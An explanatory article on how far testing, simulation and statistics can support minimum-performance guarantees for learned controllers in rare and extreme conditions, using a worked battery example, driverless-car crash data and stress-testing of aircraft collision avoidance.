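# Minimum-performance guarantees for learned controllers in rare and extreme conditions

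## What would a minimum-performance guarantee for a learned controller say?

A minimum-performance guarantee for a learned controller is a numerical claim that a physical system controlled by a trained program will perform no worse than a stated level, even in rare or extreme conditions. A controller turns measurements into actions, for example a temperature into a valve setting, or the demand on a power line into an instruction to a battery. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule connecting the two by hand, and could analyse it by hand. A learned controller gets its rule from training on data or in simulation. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants an algorithm has adjusted until the results score well. One common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.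 The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the result as a policy or control law, which maps observed states to control actions.

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, so a grid, an aircraft and a cooling system are all plants. The performance measure is the number they use to judge a run or a single decision, such as the margin left before a line overloads (higher is better throughout). The performance floor is the level that this number will not fall below under stated assumptions. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the engineers designed the controller and make claims about it. The National Academies use the term a little differently, to mean the domain that the training data covers. The difference matters because a utility can easily promise performance down to −25 °C based on data that stops at −15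 °C.

It is hard to tell how much learned control is already in service. RAND, the American research institute, describes two recent applications: AI that works as a kind of cruise control for heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and AI that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. Its researchers modelled one bitterly cold European week and found that the heating and cooling AI more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent, but RAND names no particular building. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) makes the broader claim that critical infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations, and notes that a failed AI control system at a utility could cause blackouts or cut off water.

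Such uses require much higher reliability than machine-learning researchers usually report. The National Academies put the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, at 97.0 percent correct. They compare this with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, one in a billion, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. The gap, they write, "cannot be bridged by existing ML methods alone", so engineers have to close the rest of it in the design of the whole system, for example with extra sensors and fault detection. The comparison is rough because recognising photographs is not control, the committee's account stops at the end of 2024, and the committee gives no unit for the one in a billion. An error per image is very different from an error per hour, and official failure-rate targets do have units. The comparison is still a fair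 indication of scale, since even a classifier with a hundredth of the errors would have an error rate 300,000 times the baseline.

### A battery on a 100 MW line

An invented case, small enough to work out by hand, helps to show what a guarantee has to specify. A single line feeds a town and can carry 100 MW. The town's demand is $d$, and a battery at the town's end supplies $u$, so the line carries $d-u$. The battery gives at most 40 MW and stores 80 MWh. The controller is a tiny neural network with two units, each of which passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise:

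$$u = \max(0,\ d-95) \;-\; 0.5\,\max(0,\ d-125)$$

The performance measure is the margin on the line, $100-d+u$. Up to 95 MW of demand, the battery stays idle. From 95 to 125 MW, it covers every extra megawatt, which holds the margin at exactly 5 MW. Above 125 MW, the second unit switches on and the battery covers only half of each extra megawatt. A network could easily learn a kink like this from training data with almost no hours above 125 MW.

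| Demand (MW) | Battery output (MW) | Margin (MW) | Margin at full battery output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 125 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 130 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 135 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| 140 | 37.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Demand is between 120 and 140 MW in 0.004 percent of hours, or one peak of three and a half hours per decade, and is spread evenly over that range. In all other hours it is lower. Above 140 MW no controller can hold the limit, because the line and the battery together deliver only 140 MW. These margins all assume a charged battery, but at full output the battery is empty after two hours, and following the network's instructions through the whole peak would take about 113 MWh.

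### Why an average says little about a cold snap

This network overloads the line only when demand exceeds 135 MW. That is the top quarter of the peak range, and demand is that high for about 52 minutes in ten years, so the line stays within its limit 99.999 percent of the time. But if each peak climbs through the whole range, the network overloads the line at every peak. Both results are correct, and they differ only because one counts hours and the other counts peaks.

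Averages hide this because so few hours barely affect them. If the controller's error during the peak were a hundred times its usual error, its average error over the decade would rise by only 0.4 percent. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

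Learned systems do not always do badly in extreme weather, and their overall average error does not show whether they do. The evidence from forecasting is mixed. A forecaster is not a controller, but grid controllers often act on forecasts, and there is much more data on forecasts. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) gives the errors of two learned models for Texas electricity demand in 2024 and 2025. One model's mean error rose from 1,402 MW over the whole period to 2,710 MW in the events that an outlier test flagged as extreme, while the other's barely changed, from 892 to 891 MW. In Californian data the link between temperature and error was modest, with error 3.4 percent higher above 30 °C, according to *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026). *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) found larger errors in cold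 weather, with a scaled error of about 0.84 on days below 15 °C and 0.48 on days above 35 °C, probably because households decide from day to day whether to switch a heater on.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. Most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES over 2020 as a whole. But HRES did better at almost every lead time on heat, cold and wind that exceeded the records from 1979 to 2017, and the AI models' errors were larger the further a record was exceeded.

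Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that this comparison was not like for like. Training on squared error teaches a model to output the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes among them, whereas HRES is a single run of a physical model and may well predict an extreme. They instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. In 2022, between 39 and 45 percent of record heat values lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the AI system WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found four AI ensembles ahead on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, though for wind their advantage shrank as records were broken by larger margins.

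Part of the disagreement is about scoring, since testing only on events that turned out extreme penalises even a perfect forecast of the mean. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and got the same ranking from a second test that selected events by the forecast. That test does not remove the difference between a mean and a single run, however, so the replies seem right that the result does not carry over to AI forecasts in general. A controller that runs a battery on a forecast of the mean will still tend to keep too little in reserve for the coldest evening, even if the forecast was built correctly.

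### Rare conditions, corner cases and conditions unlike anything in training

People use the word "extreme" for three different things, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for the others.

A rare condition lies inside the operating domain and has a very low probability of occurring. It need not be difficult. Demand of 122 MW is rare in the battery example, but the network handles it with 5 MW to spare. Rarity is a problem because it leaves few examples for training and testing. Researchers also tend to call fairly common conditions "extreme". *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as three or more consecutive days on which the minimum temperature is below the 5th percentile for the calendar month. Heatwaves and cold snaps together make up 6.2 to 9.8 percent of its test hours, at least 1,500 times the share for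 the peak in the battery example. A good score on those hours is evidence about performance in ordinary bad weather, but Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021, went about 8 °C below the cold-snap threshold.

A corner case is a condition in which several quantities are near their limits at once, whether or not anyone knows its probability. One example is high demand with a nearly empty battery, which may not be very rare, because a long cold spell both raises demand and drains the battery. Corner cases are hard to test because there are so many combinations. A grid with 99 loads, each at either its upper or its lower limit, has $2^{99}$ corners, about $6\times10^{29}$, and no test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

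Even when a test finds no violations, large ones may still be possible, as Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) show in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks to imitate the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within a grid's physical limits, on test grids of 57 to 793 nodes. Networks of a standard design, which predict the settings directly, never broke a limit on active power (the power that does useful work) in 5,000 test samples. When the researchers bounded the worst violation over every permitted combination of loads, they got upper bounds between 2.37 and 38.86 per unit (multiples of a fixed reference power). The search for these bounds had a time limit, so the true worst case could be much smaller. One likely reason for the gap between the test results and the bounds is that the researchers drew loads that tend to rise and fall together,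 so samples seldom had half the loads at the top of their range and half at the bottom.

A condition unlike anything in training can become common. If a new factory adds 20 MW to the town's demand, the network may regularly face a level it never met in training. The National Academies state that no one can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is hard to define when each input consists of thousands of numbers. An ice storm can also change the plant: if it brings down a parallel line, the battery's formula still applies but the 100 MW limit may not. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI struggles with cascading failures of this kind if it was designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent. Other controllers can also create new conditions. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a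 power grid and found that its overall performance began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI, partly because the remaining operators could not understand the unexpected moves.

The categories overlap. Demand of 138 MW is rare in the example, and if the training data stopped at 125 MW, it is also new to the network. It becomes a corner case if the battery is also nearly empty.

### Four forms of guarantee

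Here $x$ is a condition, $J(x)$ is the performance of the controlled plant in that condition, and $\gamma$ is the floor. In the battery example, $x$ is the demand and $J(x)$ is the margin.

A worst-case guarantee is a floor that holds for every condition in a stated set $X$:

$$J(x) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Giraud and colleagues use this form when they require a network's output to be feasible for every input in the set, and they measure a breach by its maximum over the set. For the battery network, the floor is 5 MW if $X$ is all demand up to 125 MW, zero if it runs to 135 MW, and −2.5 MW if it runs to 140 MW. Engineers can therefore raise the floor by guaranteeing it over a smaller $X$. This is respectable practice, and Frueh quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level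 of safety. The form needs no probabilities, but it assumes that $X$ contains everything that will happen, that the engineers' model of the plant is right, and that the network receives correct measurements.

A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions. The floor holds except with a small probability $e$, and because the evidence is a finite sample of conditions, the claim also carries a confidence level $c$:

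$$\Pr_{\text{sample}}\Big[\ \Pr_{x}\big(J(x) < \gamma\big) \le e\ \Big] \ \ge\ c$$

The inner probability is over the conditions the controller will meet in use, and the outer one is over the samples that could be drawn for testing. If many teams each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, at least a share $c$ of them would make a true statement. The example stipulates the distribution of demand, so no confidence level is needed, and a floor of zero holds with $e = 0.001$ percent.

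This form assumes that the test conditions are drawn independently from the same mix that the controller will meet in use. The National Academies observe that statistical guarantees like this exist but rest on assumptions that practice violates. Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the exceptions can be. For example, the battery network has a margin of at least 5 MW in 99.99 percent of hours. That would still be true if the battery did nothing during the peak and the line ran 20 to 40 MW over its limit, because the whole peak falls within the 0.01 percent of hours that the claim leaves out.

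A floor on the average of the worst outcomes repairs this defect. Choose a share $a$ of outcomes, the worst ones, and require their mean to stay above the floor:

$$\frac{1}{a}\int_0^{a} q_p \, dp \ \ge\ \gamma$$

where $q_p$ is the level of performance below which a share $p$ of outcomes falls. In finance the same quantity goes by the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk. For the worst 0.004 percent of hours the battery network averages +2.2 MW, while a battery that did nothing would average −30 MW, so the two are no longer indistinguishable. The answer depends heavily on $a$, however. Over the worst 0.002 percent of hours the network's average is exactly zero, and over the worst 0.001 percent it is −1.25 MW. The form assumes that someone knows the distribution of outcomes well enough to average over its extreme end, where there is least data. It also assumes that averaging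 makes physical sense, which for a power line is doubtful, since spare capacity at one hour of the peak does nothing for a conductor that overheats at another.

The remaining form compares the controller with the best that anyone could have done. If $J^*(x)$ is the best achievable performance in condition $x$, the guarantee limits the shortfall, which decision theorists call regret:

$$J^*(x) - J(x) \le \rho \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

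A guarantee of this kind would have to cover every input. Giraud and colleagues report that their networks came within about 4 percent of the optimal cost or better, but this is an average measured on test samples. The guarantee also assumes that $J^*$ can be computed and that all parties agree on what information the ideal controller may use. For example, with an 80 MWh battery and a peak of uncertain length, an ideal controller with perfect foresight will outperform any real one.

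The choice of performance measure also matters more here than elsewhere. If $J$ is the raw margin, the best action is always to discharge at full power, so the network's shortfall is 15 MW at a demand of 120 MW, where the line is within its limit, but only 2.5 MW at 140 MW, where the line is overloaded. If $J$ instead penalizes only megawatts above the limit, the shortfall is zero up to 135 MW of demand, reaches its maximum of 2.5 MW at 140 MW, and is zero again from 145 MW, where the network discharges the battery at full power. Under this measure, the 2.5 MW bound holds at every level of demand, including levels at which no controller could keep the line within its limit. The bound does not guarantee safety, because at 150 MW the shortfall is zero but the line is still 10 MW over its limit.

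## How much can testing alone establish?

Testing is the most direct way to support a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers run the controller under many conditions and record how the plant performs. They don't need to look inside the network, so the method works for a network of any size, and it also works for a plant that nobody can describe in equations. The strength of the guarantee depends on how many independent runs the engineers can complete, and a short calculation gives the number needed for a given guarantee.

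### Counting runs without a failure

Say that a run fails when performance drops below the floor, and suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs in a row all pass is then $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence level $c$ that the failure probability is below $p$, engineers need a streak so long that a controller with a failure probability of $p$ or more would achieve it with a chance of at most $1-c$:

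$$(1-p)^n \le 1-c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95 percent confidence, the required number of runs without a failure is therefore about $(\ln 20)/p$, or roughly $3/p$. At 99 percent confidence, it is about $4.6/p$. If one run fails, the total number required at 95 percent confidence rises to about $4.7/p$, and if two fail, to about $6.3/p$.

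| Claimed failure probability per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 |

The battery network also overloads its line in one out of every 100,000 hours. To show by observation alone that a better controller stays below that rate, the operator would need 34 years without an overload.

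### The worst run as a floor

The same calculation gives a performance floor that engineers do not have to choose in advance. If they use the worst result from 299 independent runs as the floor, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of future runs will do no worse.

The claim is false only if all 299 test runs performed above the level that exactly 1 percent of runs fall below. Each run has a 0.99 probability of doing so, so the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95 percent. With 298 runs it would be just over 5 percent. The test runs must be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the future ones, but the argument requires no other assumption about how performance varies from run to run.

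For the battery network, the result depends on how the engineers choose the 299 hours. If they pick them at random from the whole decade, there is only a 1.2 percent chance that any fall in the peak. The worst margin they see will almost certainly be 5 MW or more, and the claim that 99 percent of hours will have at least that margin is true, but the operator learns nothing from it about the cold evening when the line overloads. If the engineers instead draw 299 hours at random from the peak range of 120 to 140 MW, they can be 95 percent confident that the worst margin they see will be −2.4 MW or lower, very close to the true minimum of −2.5 MW. Waiting for that many peak hours to occur would take centuries, so this sampling needs a simulator.

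### Hours in one cold snap are not independent

The figure of 34 years assumes that each hour is an independent trial, but the hours of a single cold snap share the same weather and grid faults, and the same battery, which is either charged or empty for all of them. In the battery example, 34 years contain 300,000 hours but only about three peaks.

Counting peaks instead of hours gives a much weaker result. If a controller gets through three peaks without an overload, the operator can conclude from the formula, with 95 percent confidence, only that it fails in fewer than 63 percent of peaks. A controller that overloads the line in one peak out of three would pass all three about 30 percent of the time. To claim a failure probability below 1 percent per peak, the operator would need 299 peaks without an overload, which would take nearly 3,000 years at one peak per decade.

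The battery network itself would not last that long, because it fails at every peak that climbs through the whole range. Ordinary operation would reveal this particular defect within about a decade, but only by overloading a line.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Decades before learned controllers, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) described the limits of testing aircraft and reactor software. A typical requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, implies an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and the paper notes that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

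They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment on a program labelled A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, assuming it handles ten inputs per second. But faults take longer to find as they become rarer, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

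Extrapolation is even less convincing for a learned controller, because retraining a network after a failure can change its behaviour in conditions where it previously did well, whereas repairing one faulty line of a program leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

Redundancy is the other way around the limits of testing. If two controllers each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli replied that experiments cannot establish independence at this level, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. The assumption would be particularly hard to justify for two networks that were both trained on data without any hours above 125 MW.

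In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between building a system that meets an extreme requirement and demonstrating that it does. They argue that engineers are more often unable to do the second, so a program might well be good enough without anyone being able to know it.

Part of their case is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on evidence. Suppose that an assessor begins with no idea of the rate, treating all values as equally plausible, and then observes $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of a further $t$ hours without a failure is

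$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

On the evidence of testing alone, a system that has run for ten years without failure has a one-half chance of running for another ten. An assessor who wants to be confident about a million years after a ten-year test must have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, seems to accept this limit while still relying on statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends such testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

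Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that handle few inputs per hour, and it matters for grids. Testing time depends on how many inputs a system handles per hour and how long each takes to test. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs per second. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input per hour would need only 31.7 years of testing for the same requirement, and one that handles one input per month would need 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubted this would help much, because slow systems usually need more computation per input and testers also have to work out whether each answer was right.

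Both objections seem weaker for a controller like the battery network. It could easily make only one decision per hour, each decision takes very little arithmetic, and a simulator can calculate the margin automatically. If each simulated hour took a tenth of a second to run, 3 billion hours would take 9.5 years on one computer, or three and a half days on a thousand.

Simulation can provide enough tests, but the resulting failure rate applies only to simulated hours. If the simulator omits a kind of ice storm that occurs in one hour in a million, and the controller fails in it, a claimed failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low by a factor of a thousand. More hours in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

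### What 271 million driverless miles support

Driverless cars are the best practical example of these limits, because they rely heavily on learned components and have a large public record. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate a death rate no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula above gives 275 million miles without a single death, at 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing nearly a hundred deaths.

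In 2016 these distances looked unreachable. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate was 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for the benchmark. The published differences imply that Waymo had three of these crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

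*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports this result. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 60 to 75 percent).

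These results firmly support the claim that Waymo's cars have crashed less often, and caused fewer injuries, than the average human driver on the same city streets. Critics object that the average driver is too weak a benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that a fleet with expensive sensors has an advantage over old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study covering 25 million miles partly addresses this objection. It found that Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. How Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car remains unknown, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

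The record also gives an upper bound on Waymo's own crash rate. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles imply, at 95 percent confidence, that such crashes occur less than once in 35 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that bound is about $7\times10^{-7}$ per hour, some 700 times the National Academies' baseline of one in a billion. Even years of commercial operation have therefore produced far too little data to establish a rate that low. The calculation also assumes, incorrectly, that the cars are a single unchanging system driving in an unchanging mix of conditions.

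Fatal crash rates are harder to establish by testing. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no fatal crashes. With one, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate in the same areas, about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, only 1.1 would be expected over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over Waymo's present mileage, the same rate would give about six, so a meaningful comparison may be possible soon.

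The record is thinnest for rare conditions. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, two happened on wet roads. Nobody can turn that into a crash rate, because neither Waymo nor the government publishes how many miles the cars drove on wet roads. Estimates for small subgroups are also unreliable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the rate for human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

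The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and researchers have long done the same for systems such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging a technology's effect on road safety, but a guarantee has to be about the controller now in use. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero, and at Waymo's present pace of about two million miles a week, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. Waymo bases its case for new releases on a separate safety case prepared before deployment, not on this record.

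Phil Koopman, an automotive safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Infobae's article that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases. His criticism is fair for rare conditions, but it does not undermine the comparison of injury crashes, which an outside group largely reproduced with its own method.

### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. They may have reviewed its design, proved properties of part of it, or run an earlier version for years. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use such evidence without overstating it. Strigini and Povyakalo developed one version in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), and Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied the approach to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*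 (2020).

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify one, and the tail of the distribution, where they have the least evidence, can determine the result. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than some demanding level $p_0$. The calculation then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

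With a failure-free record, it is easy to find that distribution. Suppose that the claim is a failure probability of at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $p_0$. Good controllers earn the least credit from $n$ passes if they are as bad as the belief permits, so the least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $p_0$. Bad controllers are hardest to rule out if they are only just bad, so it puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. The probability that the claim is true after $n$ passes is therefore at least

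$$\frac{\theta\,(1-p_0)^n}{\theta\,(1-p_0)^n+(1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

The table below gives the failure-free time needed to bring this to 95 percent, with $p_0$ set at a tenth of $p$. The last row repeats the earlier figures for comparison.

| Prior belief $\theta$ that the controller is ten times better than claimed | Claim: below 1 in 100,000 per hour | Claim: below 1 in a billion per hour |
|---|---|---|
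| 50% | 37 years | 373,000 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 197,000 years |
| 90% | 9.5 years | 95,000 years |
| 94% | 2.4 years | 24,000 years |
| None (zero-failure formula) | 34 years | 342,000 years |

A prior belief of 90 percent cuts the testing by a factor of about 3.6. For Kalra and Paddock's death rate, it would reduce 275 million miles to 76 million. With a belief of 50 percent, the test is slightly longer than under the zero-failure formula. That is partly because the method assumes the worst at each step, and partly because its 95 percent is the probability that this claim about this controller is true, whereas a confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is.

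The method makes testing practical for moderate claims but helps little with extreme ones. The testing time for a one-in-a-billion claim becomes feasible only when $\theta$ is so close to 95 percent that the assessor already believed the claim before testing.

The method is more powerful when the prior belief is that the controller has no fault at all, the case Strigini and Povyakalo studied. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that the controller has no fault, and then observes ten years without a failure. The chance of another ten years without a failure is at least 97 percent, no matter how often a faulty controller would fail. This is because a controller that fails often would probably have failed already, while one that fails very rarely will probably get through the next decade too. For an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula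 puts the chance of another ten failure-free years at only 50 percent.

The 90 percent is much harder to justify. For hand-written software, assessors can point to the design process and to how similar products have performed. But if a neural network's training data barely includes the peak, the belief that the network has no fault there would be a guess. A mathematical proof about the network would be a better basis for that figure.

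### Bounding the average of the worst outcomes

Counting failures doesn't measure how severe they are. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use test runs to bound the severity of bad outcomes as well. Their examples are a small racing car that steers through a corridor using a laser range-finder and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline.

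Each run first gets a single score, the smallest distance from breaking the rule at any moment. A car whose closest approach to the wall is one metre scores 1, and a car that breaks the rule scores below zero. Because the whole run counts as one trial, successive moments within it can depend on each other, and only the runs have to be independent.

The method uses $N$ such numbers to bound two quantities. One is the value-at-risk, which in terms of margins is the level that all but a stated share of runs stay above. The floor from the worst of 299 runs is a bound of the same kind, but for a share of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, the method's formula needs about 139,000 runs before it gives any bound. It needs more runs because the mathematics behind it covers every share and every sample size at once. An engineer who wants a single floor for a single share can use the simple argument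 with far fewer runs.

Their other quantity is the conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $a$ of outcomes. To bound it from data, engineers need a limit $M_{\min}$ on how bad any outcome could be. If they sort the observed margins from best to worst as $M_1,\dots,M_N$ and set $M_{N+1}=M_{\min}$, then with confidence $c$ the average of the worst share $a$ is at least

$$M_{\min}+\frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(M_i-M_{i+1})\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{i}{N}-s-(1-a)\Big),\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-c}}{2N}}$$

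In effect, the formula replaces the best share $s$ of the runs with runs at the worst possible margin. This share allows for bad outcomes that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows.

In the battery example, the true average margin over the worst 10 percent of peak hours is −2 MW. Since demand in this range never exceeds 140 MW and the battery can at worst do nothing, $M_{\min}$ is −40 MW. With 1,000 simulated peak hours, $s$ is 3.9 percent, and even a perfectly typical sample guarantees only that the average is above about −17 MW. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumed −40 MW rather than from the network's behaviour. With 100,000 simulated hours, the bound improves to about −3.5 MW.

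Smaller shares require many more runs. The formula gives nothing better than $M_{\min}$ until $s$ is smaller than $a$, which takes about $1.5/a^2$ runs at 95 percent confidence. For the worst 0.004 percent of all hours, which is the whole peak, the operator would need more than 900 million randomly chosen hours. Tighter formulas exist, but they all require either sampling the peak many times or assuming something about it.

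Cleaveland and colleagues also show that if a real run never departs from the matching simulated run by more than $\Delta$, the bounds worsen by at most $\Delta$ on the real plant. Proving such a limit is difficult. Their general method for calculating $\Delta$ allows for errors that grow over time, so the limit can become too loose to be useful on long runs, and it doesn't cover conditions that the model leaves out. The same reasoning is more useful for choosing between controllers. If one controller's risk in simulation is lower than another's by at least $2\Delta$, its risk on the real plant will be no higher than the other's, even when $\Delta$ is too large for either controller's performance floor to be of much use.

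## Can rare failures be produced on purpose in simulation?

In a simulator, engineers can choose the conditions, so they don't have to wait a decade for a peak or simulate millions of ordinary hours to reach one. They can search for a single failure (falsification) or work out how often failures occur (estimation). Only estimation can support a probabilistic guarantee. In the battery example, one simulated hour at 136 MW proves that the network can overload the line, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because that depends on how often demand exceeds 135 MW.

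For many systems, some failures are clearly possible. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver, human or automatic, to avoid a collision. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the frequency of failures as more informative than their existence in settings such as city traffic. Discovering what needs repair still takes less computation with a search for individual failures, provided that the failures it finds could plausibly happen.

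### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looks for the most probable way to reach a failure. An ordinary simulator draws its disturbances, such as gusts of wind or a pilot's turns, at random. Here a reinforcement-learning program chooses them instead, one time step after another, and receives a reward at each step:

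$$r_t=\begin{cases}\log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues}\\ R & \text{if it ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$, $R$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one earns the highest total reward. The penalty $-d$ guides the program before it has found any failure, because runs that come closer to failing receive a smaller penalty.

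Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic comes from numerical optimisation rather than a neural network, but the method works without knowledge of the system's internals. The US aviation authority supplied the prototype as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save a promising moment and return to it. Instead, the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the run from the start. It divided its effort between seeds that had led to high rewards and seeds it had rarely tried.

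The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and then followed the same climb rate, which left them no further apart. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

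The program deliberately chose the disturbances, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. When other researchers ran nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 out of every 10,000. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in the 82 encounters where the search found no near-collision, either none was possible or the search missed it.

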